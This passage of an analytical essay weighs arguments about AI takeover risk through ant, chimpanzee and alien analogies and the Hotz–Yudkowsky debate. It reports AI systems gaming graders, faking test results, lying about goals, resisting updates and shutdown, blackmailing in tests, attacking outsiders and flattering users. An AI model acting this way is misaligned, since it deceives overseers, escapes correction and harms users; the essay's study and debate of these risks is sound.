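The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to dismiss in this way. When one method of fooling the scorer failed, they tried others, divided the work and kept going for days. MIRI uses Stockfish to illustrate the same pursuit of a fixed aim through changing plans. Hacker-Opus behaved similarly when it had a grader to satisfy.

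Stockfish plays to win the current game and does nothing to secure weaker opponents for the next one. Qi and colleagues and Anthropic both looked for goals that extended beyond the task and found none. The evidence so far best fits the view that training can produce goals that last as long as the task. Such goals are more than bad habits, and they were enough to make agents attack outsiders who had nothing to do with their work. But they are not the lasting goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which an AI would protect from its makers and act on years later.

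This is less reassuring for longer tasks. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An agent told to run a business for a year would have more time to gather resources or resist interference, even without any goal beyond its assignment. Concern for their own scores also doesn't fully explain why some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their own task to gather information that would help the others. Many of those agents may have believed they faced disqualification anyway, in which case they were giving up little.

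It can also be unclear why a system seeks reward. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. Such a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. OpenAI's definition deliberately covers both. The two kinds of model could behave identically while a grader is present, but only the one with another goal would have a reason to wait for a better opportunity to pursue it.

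### What each side should predict

The two positions imply different results in experiments that researchers could run on the next few generations of AI systems:

| Test | If Yudkowsky and Soares are right | If Barnett and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train against a known fault | it fades in familiar tests but returns in unfamiliar work | it fades in both |
| A model has good evidence that nobody is checking | it behaves worse | it behaves about the same |
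| Researchers examine why agents misbehaved | aims that outlast the task begin to appear | the aims remain success and approval |
| Models become more capable | failures become more serious or better hidden | failures become rarer and milder with each correction |

The results so far are split. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox test and the lack of any aim beyond the task are what Barnett and colleagues' view predicts. The unmentioned shortcuts in Google's accidental experiment and the faults that reappear with a programming template fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. So does the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which one of the investigators called "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

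The test with an unwatched model would be the most informative but also the hardest to run, because the researchers are watching. Anthropic's edited transcripts are a start, since they change what a model has reason to believe and keep everything else the same. When Anthropic's researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, the model became more willing to admit that it might have done harm.

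## Ants and chimpanzees: what a gap in intelligence implies

Suppose training gives a superintelligence goals nobody intended. People might still survive if pursuing those goals didn't harm them, or if they could win a conflict with it. Speakers who doubt both usually draw analogies to animals. They use ants to show that a stronger species can destroy a weaker one without hating it, and chimpanzees to show that a modest difference in brains can give one species control over another's future.

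Debaters often say that an AI would be to us as we are to ants. This combines two claims, that the AI would be far more capable than us and that it would not care about us. A listener can accept one without the other, since parents are far more capable than their babies but still care about them.

### Harm without malice

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI complained that press reports had people worrying about evil machines. Hawking agreed that the reports were misleading and said the real risk was competence, not malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who floods an anthill without hating ants. A year later the writer Sam Harris made the same comparison in a talk that Davey (2016) summarised in *Sam Harris TED Talk*. Harris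 said that people don't hate ants, but that when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, "we annihilate them without a qualm."

In the 2023 debate with Hotz, Yudkowsky defended his old saying that an AI does not have to hate people to have another use for their atoms. The saying makes the same point as the ant analogy.

The ant comparison is a good answer to anyone who asks why an AI would hate us, because it shows that an AI could harm us without hating us. It works as a forecast only if the AI is also indifferent to people and in conflict with them over resources. A builder who cared about ants would move the nest, and one with no reason to dig there would leave it alone.

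*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that indifference grows with the gap in intelligence. People do care less about ants than about apes, but that comparison changes only the weaker species. When the gap is wider because the stronger species is more intelligent, the pattern can reverse. Chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale forest have hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that local numbers collapsed, while only humans set up reserves to protect other species. We therefore can't infer much from the size of the gap about how much the stronger side will care.

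A biologist raised the other condition with Hawking, writing that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection favored reproduction, and that an AI might have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that an AI could have any goal but replied, as MIRI does, that almost any goal gives it a reason to survive and gather resources. The ant comparison assumes that argument is correct and adds only that the conflict needn't involve hatred.

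Ants are also an odd choice for illustrating extinction. Researchers estimate that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or 2.5 million for every person. Roads and dams destroy colonies but don't endanger most ant species. Read literally, the comparison implies that an AI would kill the people in its way and that humanity would survive elsewhere. A speaker who predicts that everyone dies has to argue that the AI's projects would eventually cover the whole Earth.

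### Jupiter first

Hotz challenged that step, saying that he would fight back with other people and AI on his side, so a superintelligence seeking atoms would take easier ones first, such as Jupiter's. He said the AIs might come for people once they had used the other planets and surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, but he saw no reason to worry until then.

Patel, the moderator, asked why the AIs wouldn't kill him after that. Hotz replied that it would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that this was not how exponential growth works.

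Posting the next day as geohot, Hotz estimated that the world's computers needed 16 more doublings to match the processing power of all human brains. At about four years per doubling, that would take about 64 years. He expected machines to take over the world's work gradually, and thought an economy that doubled every two years sounded "awesome".

Mercury, Venus and Mars together contain about as much matter as Earth, and Jupiter contains 318 times as much. Suppose an AI has used up the three small planets, and the total amount of matter it has used doubles every two years. It would finish Jupiter after log₂(319), or about 8.3, more doublings, in less than 17 years. Energy would take longer to run out. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so energy use would have to double 44 times to reach the Sun's full output. That would take 88 years at two years per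 doubling, or about a thousand years at 23 years per doubling, which is Hotz's figure for the world economy's present pace.

An economy can grow without using matter and energy at the same rate, so these are the shortest times possible at his growth rate, not forecasts. But they show that even a large solar system would provide surprisingly little extra time if growth is fast. In his answer to Patel, Hotz also gives up the claim that people would be safe, so the remaining disagreement is about when the danger would arrive.

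Yudkowsky also thought a superintelligence would deal with people first, not last, because they could build a second superintelligence. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the ant comparison, because people don't flood anthills for fear of what the ants might build. The AI would be attacking people as a threat, and speakers who argue this would have to show that killing people was easier than keeping them from building anything.

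Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responds to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose that fraction of the Sun's light. The essay compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18, the same fraction of his $170 billion, which he doesn't give people just because they ask.

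This shows that someone may refuse a favor even when it would cost them very little. But Arnault has a reason to refuse that an AI would lack. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, while the AI would have only one Earth to leave sunlight for. Rich people also give much larger shares of their wealth to causes they care about, so even a slight concern for humanity could be enough, and the argument works only against an AI that has no such concern.

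### Why people don't trade with ants

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if they had something to offer. A common reply is "We don't trade with ants." The researcher Katja Grace (2023) took this reply literally and asked why we don't.

Grace thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want or nothing we couldn't take, is wrong, because ants could do a lot of useful work that nobody can take by force. They could clean the inside of pipes, repair cracks, chase pests off crops or leave a house when asked. She estimated the price of having a colony clean a small cafeteria's floor. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms of food, which costs about $3 as sugar. She allowed $5 in case the ants wanted more than bare subsistence. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about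 70 grams a day. Grace guessed that a day's crumbs on the floor weigh less than a torn-up bread roll, about 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for $5 a day, compared with about $35 for an hour of human cleaning.

Grace notes that even very simple messages can be worth a lot. If we could tell ants that we would put out honey for them when they left the kitchen, both sides would gain. We can't make this deal because we can't explain it to them. Ants may also lack the concepts involved, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. People have both the concepts and the memory, and AI systems can already talk to them.

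Grace points out that ants can do things we can't, but that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI, so she doesn't conclude that people will be safe. One reader of her essay doubted that an AI strong enough to take control would ever still gain by keeping people around. Another replied that AI currently can't do anything without people, and that nobody had explained how it would stop depending on them.

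Horses are a better test of her argument than ants. They understood commands and worked for their food, and people kept them for thousands of years. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. If a person's work is worth ten cents an hour to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth a dollar an hour in another use, the AI does better without the person.

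Being able to make agreements also doesn't mean being able to enforce them. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations, which had traded furs with Europeans for generations. Both sides understood the terms, but the United States broke many of the treaties once settlers wanted the land. Grace's essay shows that ants are the wrong example, but anyone who argues that trade would protect people also has to explain why a much stronger AI would keep its agreements.

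Ants also had no part in making humans, whereas AI developers choose what their systems are rewarded for, test early versions and decide whether to release them. Developers also have years to notice a threat coming. This gives people an advantage over ants, although its value depends on how well developers can control what their systems learn.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell uses gorillas to make the argument about ability in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that about ten million years ago the gorilla's ancestors created the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He calls this the gorilla problem, and he was still using it on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (December 2025).

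In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk for researchers, Russell (2024) made the argument without the gorilla analogy. He reasoned that people's power over the world comes from their intelligence, so machines more intelligent than people would also be more powerful, and people could not expect to keep power over them forever. He concluded that developers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

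Yudkowsky prefers the comparison with chimpanzees, which he used on Bankless to explain why people reached the Moon and other apes didn't. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee brain, which has about 28 billion. Yet there are at least 27,000 people for every wild chimpanzee, and people decide how much forest the chimpanzees keep. If such a small difference in brains had such a large effect, an AI might not have to be vastly more intelligent than people to leave them just as helpless.

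But neurons alone don't give a species control. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, the brain's outer layer, more than twice as many as a human, yet it has no hands and can't make fire.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so a gap in intelligence is not enough by itself to give one species control over another. He considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Russell concedes this difference in passing when he says the gorillas' ancestors created the human line "accidentally, to be sure". Despite these objections, by May 2022 Carlsmith put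 the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

Hotz also objected to the comparison on the grounds that humans are general-purpose and chimpanzees are not, and that this difference is not simply one of scale. Yudkowsky answered that humans are more general than chimpanzees but not fully general. If Hotz is right, our ancestors became general in a step that cannot be repeated, and an AI could be faster than people but could not do anything that is beyond them in principle.

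Even if people could in principle understand everything a superintelligence did, that would protect them less than it sounds, because they could still understand it too late. With enough paper, a person could carry out all of Stockfish's calculations by hand. But an engine that examines a million positions a second does in one second what would take a person almost two years at a minute per position.

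Hotz also pointed out that all human brains together have far more computing power than all the machines in the world. Yudkowsky accepted this but called it misleading, because people are so bad at combining their thinking.

### Brains or culture

How well people combine their thinking may matter more than the size of their brains. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) dates *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago. For the first 290,000 of those years, people had roughly the brains they have now, but they probably numbered no more than a few million, and they had no power over the fate of apes as a whole.

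The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose work Carlsmith cites, credits culture, because people learn from each other and their knowledge builds up over generations beyond what anyone could work out alone. Carlsmith notes that in many environments a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved to death in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had eaten the same local fern as the Yandruwandha but hadn't learned to prepare it properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

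Researchers gave the same tests to two-year-old children and to chimpanzees of various ages. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

Individual intelligence still matters in this account, because a species needs an unusual brain to learn so much from others, and somebody has to make each improvement. But if culture made most of the difference, humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly by accumulating a great deal of knowledge where the others had almost none. An AI would not have the same advantage over people, who already have libraries and laboratories and can often learn from what an AI discovers.

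Pessimists can use the cultural account too. Language models start out trained on much of what people have written. Carlsmith observes that artificial systems are easier to copy than brains and can share information more easily, so a population of AIs might accumulate knowledge faster than people do. They could also form groups and build their own technology. Henrich's work therefore weakens the claim that a slightly better brain is enough to take control, but it does not show that AIs would lack whatever else is needed.

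### Neither powerless nor all-powerful

Both animal comparisons show only the end of a long process. Listeners picture people who can build dams and ants that can't object, or a chimpanzee in a zoo that humans built. Barnett and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave out the stages that matter most for safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". At first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. Once it is strong enough, any attempt it made would succeed, so the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues ask why the change should be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, with failures that people can learn from. They make the same point about genetically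 engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but there would have been plenty of chances to notice problems before then.

Microsoft's antitrust case fits the description. In 2000 an American judge ordered the company to split in two, and a year later an appeals court overturned the order. Microsoft and the government both had real power, and the dispute ended without destroying either.

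But Microsoft consists of people, who need salaries, can go to prison and can't copy themselves. If the company had tried to seize power, many of them would have refused to help. Carlsmith argues that corporations in general depend on human abilities and mostly follow human values in ways that a company made up entirely of AIs would not. The Microsoft example shows that partial power exists, but not how long an AI would remain in that range.

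Yudkowsky and Soares deny that slow progress would help much. They imagine people trying to enslave young dragons, and say that once the dragons mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would behave, whereas developers have made successive language models much more obedient. They are right that the dragons are not evidence. But the dragon story is about whether an AI would keep obeying once it no longer had to, and improvements in weaker systems are limited evidence about that.

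### A fairer sample of unequal species

Ants and chimpanzees are two of the thousands of species whose fate people strongly affect. A fair reference class would include all of them, and their outcomes vary greatly.

| Relationship | Example | Why people spare or destroy them | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pets | dogs | people enjoy their company | hundreds of millions |
| livestock | chickens | people eat them | over 20 billion at any time |
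| conservation | mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes | people value them for their own sake | from about 250 in 1981 to 600 in 2016 |
| neglect | ants | people mostly have no reason to bother | about 20 quadrillion |
| replacement | American horses and mules | machines do their work | from about 26 million to 3 million in 45 years |
| extinction | Steller's sea cow | hunters wanted the meat | none, 27 years after Europeans found it |

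Complete extinction is fairly rare in this class. Just over 1 percent of mammal species have died out since 1500, though about a quarter of the rest are at risk. The rate is much higher among large animals that breed slowly, a group that includes humans. Most of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, though researchers still debate how much the climate contributed. Extinction also doesn't require a large gap in intelligence. Neanderthals, whose brains were as big as ours, died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory.

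Loss of control is much more common than extinction. Dogs, chickens and gorillas have fared very differently, but none of them chose their situation, and people could change it. These cases are therefore better evidence for Russell's claim that a less intelligent species may depend on what a more intelligent one allows than for the claim that everyone would die. They also show that survival can be a poor measure of success. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, but most chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks.

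Humans are the dominant species in all of these cases, so the cases are not independent. They also cover a short period. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 of them, so chimpanzees may yet outlast us. This possibility offers little reassurance about AI, because a superintelligence that destroyed itself could destroy humans too.

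Which row of the table people would end up in depends mainly on what an AI wanted from them. Elon Musk has at different times compared humanity's position under AI to that of house cats and of ants in the path of a road. Even the row for neglect may be too hopeful, because an AI might not share people's reason for keeping Earth fit for ants. Humans need breathable air, fresh water and living soil, and preserving these also benefits most other animals. An AI's computers would need none of these, and the oxygen in air corrodes metal.

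## Arriving aliens: how foreign an AI's motives would be

Nobody has met an alien, so nobody can check claims about aliens the way they can check claims about ants and chimpanzees. Speakers like the comparison anyway, because it makes humanity the weaker species and because few listeners assume that visitors from another star would be kind. Some use it to argue that people should start preparing for AI now, and others to argue that an AI would not care about people.

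### A message from the sky

Stuart Russell uses the alien analogy to argue for urgency. In *Human Compatible* he imagines a superior alien civilization emailing the United Nations to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell thinks a real message like this would cause pandemonium, whereas most people have taken the prospect of superintelligent AI calmly.

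The argument doesn't require the aliens to be hostile. A government that saw only a one-in-twenty chance of harm would still want to spend those decades preparing. But the argument does require that the aliens are coming, and their email announcing it removes all doubt. With AI, people have only forecasts, and the forecasters disagree. Ross Scott, who doubted that software would make the jump to actual intelligence, could fairly answer that there has been no such announcement for AI.

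Russell himself points out another difference, which is that people have some say over AI but would have none over an alien fleet. Developers can delay a system or build it differently, so preparation is worth more than it would be in the story.

### What Hotz granted

About 15 minutes into his 2023 debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz, the skeptic, raised the argument about motives. "If aliens were to show up here, we're dead, right?" he asked. According to a listener's transcript, Yudkowsky answered that it depended on the aliens. If he knew nothing else about them, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice." Hotz said that aliens who had managed to get here must at least be able to kill us, and Yudkowsky agreed. Hotz hadn't expected the point to be controversial. He accepted that people would be in trouble against minds billions of times smarter than humanity.

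Hotz was therefore at least as pessimistic about aliens as Yudkowsky was, but he disputed that AI would be like them. Later in the debate, he said that humanity had been through worse than an engineered disease, and Yudkowsky asked if it had ever fought off waves of alien invasions. Hotz protested that this was unfair, and from his point of view it was, because Yudkowsky was taking for granted that AI would be like aliens.

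The disagreements that Hotz listed the next day were about AI's speed and ability, not about aliens. He expected the machines to rise gradually and many problems to stay hard for a superintelligence. He thought it could not crack AES, a standard method of encryption, and saw no more reason to think it could design diamond robots at the first attempt. He also expected it to write software with bugs, because a competitor that took the time to avoid every bug would lose. He would still expect people to cope even if the machines' motives were as foreign as any alien's.

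A rough calculation separates the two questions. Suppose a listener gives an AI a 5 percent chance of being nice if its motives are like an alien's and a 90 percent chance if they are not. If *q* is the chance that they are, then

P(nice) = 0.05*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)

A listener who sets *q* at 0.2 gets 73 percent, and one who sets it at 0.9 gets 13.5 percent. Another of the debate's listeners thought aliens had at least a 50 percent chance of being as morally wise as the wisest humans. Using 50 percent instead of 5 raises the result from 73 to 82 percent when *q* is 0.2, and from 13.5 to 54 percent when *q* is 0.9. The estimate of how kind aliens would be therefore matters mostly to people who already think an AI would resemble one.

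Yudkowsky's 5 percent is also a guess, since there is no record of encounters with aliens to base it on. Aliens are as unfamiliar to listeners as AI is, so listeners have to draw their intuitions about them from something else. Many draw on human history, as Hawking did when he compared an alien visit to Columbus's landing in America. Others may draw on their beliefs about AI. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, complains that economists have neglected the threat from alien civilizations that are artificial. Anyone who pictures the aliens as machines is comparing AI with AI, so the comparison can't add any evidence.

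The alien comparison can still help someone question the assumption that any clever mind would be decent to people. They will probably hesitate to assume this of an alien, and can then ask what makes an AI different.

### Born into society

In 2024 Matthew Barnett described the future he expected, stressing that this was a picture to set beside the popular analogies, not an argument. In it, AIs "will be born directly into our society", and people will shape them to fill roles that humans have now. The AIs will speak human languages and share many human concepts because they learned from human writing. They will work beside people everywhere and give friendship to hundreds of millions. People will inspect them, test them and choose among them. AI will improve step by step, and regulation will grow along with its effects.

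Some of these differences affect how much warning or control people would have more than they affect what an AI would want. One is that AI develops gradually. Another is that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody could do to an alien's brain. AI systems also still depend on people for power and chips, whereas aliens who crossed interstellar space would have brought what they needed.

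Customers influence an AI's behavior more directly, since they keep using the systems they like and drop the others. But they choose what pleases them, which may not be good for them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT overly flattering. An alien that had never needed to please customers would not have that reason to flatter people.

Training on human writing is the most important difference, because it could give an AI some human motives as well as human vocabulary. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the effect to making the task easier for monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys who have to type only the first act of *Hamlet*, with their typos corrected, are astronomically more likely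 to succeed than monkeys who have to type all of Shakespeare, but they still have no real chance.

Shakespeare's works run to about five million characters. The odds against typing them at random on a 27-key keyboard are a number with about seven million digits. For the first act of *Hamlet*, which has roughly 40,000 characters, the number has only about 57,000 digits, assuming no help with typos.

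Unlike the monkeys in the typewriter analogy, a language model does not type at random. It was trained on many copies of *Hamlet* and can reproduce long passages. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it has learned the words without learning to want what people mean by them. That may be true, but the analogy only shows how badly a random search would miss, and the two sides disagree about whether training searches for motives in anything like a random way.

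*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* offers a better reason for doubt. It argues that language models learn to predict "logs of human thoughts" rather than the thoughts themselves, and contrasts them with an imaginary model trained on a series of brain scans. Someone who writes "I'm fine" produces the same log whether or not it is true. Much writing also depends on things outside anyone's head. For example, the best way to predict the next line of a tide table is to model the Moon rather than the clerk who typed it.

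This makes it likely that language models think in ways that people don't, but they could still have the same goals as people. Two accountants can reach the same tax bill, one with an abacus and the other with a spreadsheet. The danger is that two methods that normally agree might give different answers in unusual cases.

### Are aliens too kind a comparison?

Soares thinks AI would be worse than aliens. He has argued that an AI built with anything like current methods would probably produce a far less valuable future than a random alien species would, even by the standards of someone who welcomes very different kinds of mind.

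Soares's reason is that aliens would at least have evolved. Human ancestors lived in groups where success depended on more than close relatives, and they weren't clever enough to work out exactly what each favor was worth. He thinks this helped produce a concern for others that people later extended to strangers and animals. Some alien species may have evolved in a similar way, but no AI has. Even so, he guesses that most aliens would not be glad to meet us, and that many would trade with us only because they couldn't kill us.

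Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same biology. One listener to the Hotz debate saw no reason to expect a species that evolved by competing to be kinder than an AI whose development people partly control and whose insides they can scan. The listener wrote that evolution selects for values people don't want, while developers select for values they do want. Another listener replied that humans also evolved by competing, yet there was at least a 5 percent chance that they would spare a harmless alien species.

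Both are right about evolution, which made people generous to friends and often brutal to rivals. Aliens that also evolved would be easier for us to understand, but they could also want the same land and water we do. An AI has no ancestors who fought over territory, but it was trained on a great deal of text by people whose ancestors did.

### Six signs of "alien drives"

Present AI systems offer something better than guesses about aliens. On Clearer Thinking, Soares said that warning signs of "weird alien drives" were already visible. The fullest list of these signs is in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the book's supplement, which gives six cases, mostly from 2025:

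- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left notes for itself and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models from several companies were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were, to avoid being updated.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked the results of programming tests. One user said that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where this was harder to spot.
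- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases as far as psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the most weight on cases where chatbots feed users' delusions. A chatbot will say that feeding a delusion is harmful when asked in general terms, but it may still feed one hours into a conversation with a vulnerable person. They suggest that it may lose track of what it knows in such a long conversation, or may be pursuing something else, such as a certain upbeat rhythm in the user's replies.

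Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are "distinctly human". People cheat, flatter, blackmail and scheme to keep their jobs, and Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the list fits a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien drives, so it supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show.

They have a point about the list. Even the gap between what a chatbot says and does is familiar, since plenty of people smoke despite knowing it is harmful. But a language model's misbehaviour would look human whatever caused it, because the model learned to act by imitating human writing. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly talk as weak evidence of friendly motives. By the same reasoning, humanlike scheming is weak evidence of humanlike motives.

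The researchers' choice of scenario matters too. In the best-known blackmail test, Claude read emails revealing that the engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team as saying the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The scenario resembles the plot of a television drama, so it isn't surprising that the model behaved like a character in one.

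Some apparent drives may not be drives. In a different set of tests, AI models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do.

### Things no person would do

In notes on Barnett and colleagues' essay, the critic who signs as S.K. offered stranger examples. One version of GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit. Two Claude models drifted into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss" when left to talk to copies of themselves. The book's supplement has a second, similar list, which Barnett and colleagues mostly don't address in their reply. The table shows what is and isn't human about some of these cases.

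| Behaviour | What is human about it | What is odd about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok calls itself MechaHitler | antisemitism | an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims set it off |
| GPT-4o promotes spirals | people start cults and recruit for them | nobody trained it to care about spirals |
| GPT-5 writes overwrought prose | so do many authors | other AI models admire it |
| Claude walls Minecraft players into a small box | people can be overprotective | it does this repeatedly, to protect them |
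| A chatbot mentions its hunger or its ex-wife | the sentences are ordinary | it has no stomach and no past |

The content of these behaviours usually comes from people, but their triggers and the way they fit together are strange. According to S.K., the instruction behind the Grok incident asked only that such claims be well supported. A human employee told to speak frankly would not normally start using Hitler's name. Someone at xAI wrote the instruction for ordinary use, which also weakens one of Barnett and colleagues' objections. They argue that AI systems act in alien ways mainly when somebody feeds them text designed to derail them, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to face such text.

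GPT-5's prose is the example that best supports Yudkowsky and Soares. If models scored one another's writing in training, as they often do, a style that models rated highly but readers didn't like could spread, much as sucralose caught on with people who like sugar. Nobody has shown that this explains GPT-5's prose. But "alien drive" ought to mean a preference that AI systems share and people don't. The hungry chatbot is much weaker evidence, since any imitator of human writing would sometimes produce such a sentence.

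Researchers could also test the idea of an upbeat rhythm in users' replies. They could give a model a choice between answers that leave a simulated user cheerful but deluded and answers that leave the user gloomy but well informed. If they varied the tone of the replies and the user's welfare separately, they could see which one the model's choices followed.

Yudkowsky also draws the distinction by describing the helpful assistant as a character and the AI as an unseen actress who is playing it for now. The supplement makes the same point with the example that a model playing a sea captain doesn't become one. Optimists reply that a strange creature met on the savannah might well hide its purposes, but developers trained the AI to behave as it does. It isn't obvious what in that training would have given a language model anything like an actress's life outside the theatre.

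The "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers found inside a misbehaving model supports part of each view. A network can apparently switch between characters, as an actress changes roles, and the characters are recognisably human. But the finding doesn't show that the network has plans of its own behind those characters. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that it does, and offer role-playing only as a simple alternative to the idea that an AI is whatever it sounds like. They also warn that lessons from today's models may not apply to a superintelligence. That warning applies to the six cases as much as to the models' everyday good behaviour.

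### If the motives were human

Barnett and colleagues think AI systems have roughly human drives, and they find this reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares favor making people more intelligent, so they presumably accept superintelligent humans, and Barnett and colleagues see no reason to treat AIs that are "morally similar to humans" differently.

A reader of the essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring. The reader wrote that a human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person would want things that others don't. S.K. added that giving AI human drives might make controlling it no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis. Columbus and his men had entirely human motives, and within a few decades of their arrival, forced labour, violence and disease had destroyed most of the Taíno population of Hispaniola.

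Another reader was less worried, because no human has anywhere near that much power. By this reader's figures, Elon Musk's fortune of $765 billion was about half a percent of the value of all the world's listed companies. People with bad motives usually face many others who can stop them, and AI systems might restrain one another in the same way if there were many of them with different aims.

Copying an AI could remove the protection that comes from differences between individuals. Suppose one person in a hundred would seize power if given the chance. A group of a thousand different people would then contain about ten who would try it and 990 who might resist. A thousand copies of one person would probably all be loyal, but there would be a one in a hundred chance that all of them would try it and none would resist. Copies put in different situations might come to disagree, but they would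 start with the same weaknesses.

In one respect, an AI with human motives could be worse than one with alien motives. Russell once said that building superintelligent AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. People have always objected to slavery, and an AI with human drives probably would too, whereas a truly foreign mind might not.

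## Whether the analogies helped debaters find their disagreement

An analogy that proves little about AI can still be useful in a debate if it helps the speakers find what they disagree about. One way to check is to see whether each speaker responded to a comparison by questioning one of its assumptions or by changing the subject.

### Ninety minutes with Hotz

Hotz opened his 2023 debate with Yudkowsky by accepting the orthogonality thesis and agreeing that an AI could improve itself. He denied that an AI could improve rapidly on a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond robots, which he called an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that his argument required only a large enough gap in ability, not rapid improvement, and asked how large a gap Hotz would consider fatal. An answer might have given them a crux within five minutes. Hotz instead asked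 when superintelligence would arrive, and he returned to timing at least four more times.

One listener described the talk in their notes as wandering among ten to twenty metaphors and talking points. The table shows what followed six of the comparisons.

| Minute | Comparison | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | arriving aliens | they agreed that such aliens could kill us, then discussed international control of AI chips |
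| 24 | Kasparov against the World | Yudkowsky said no human team could beat Stockfish 15 |
| 26 | planets, moons and suns | Hotz asked why the AIs would work together |
| 55 | how humans became intelligent | Hotz asked if superintelligences would be perfectly rational |
| 67 | waves of alien invaders | Hotz called it unfair and soon moved on to competition among early humans |
| 77 | humans and chimpanzees | they disagreed about how general humans are, then returned to diamond robots |

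Yudkowsky's image of people as planets and hostile AIs as suns did the most to move the debate forward. Taken literally, his claim that planets can never add up to a sun is wrong. The Sun has the mass of about 333,000 Earths, so if each person were an Earth, humanity would outweigh more than 24,000 suns. The image works only if thinking doesn't add up the way mass does. Yudkowsky had just used the chess engine Stockfish to argue for that, so the image gave Hotz no new reason to believe it.

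But the image also included the claim that the suns would act together, which Hotz challenged. Humans fight wars against each other, he said, so why would this be humans against machines? None of the four standard comparisons raises that question. Chess has only two sides, the evolution argument is about the goals of a single mind, and speakers usually treat the people who pave over an anthill, or the aliens on their way to Earth, as one group.

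Two minutes later they were discussing whether an AI would want Hotz's atoms. They returned to cooperation 50 minutes into the debate, moved on to diamond robots, and came back to cooperation at 82 minutes. Hotz then said they had found the whole crux, 56 minutes after he had first asked about it.

### Was it a crux?

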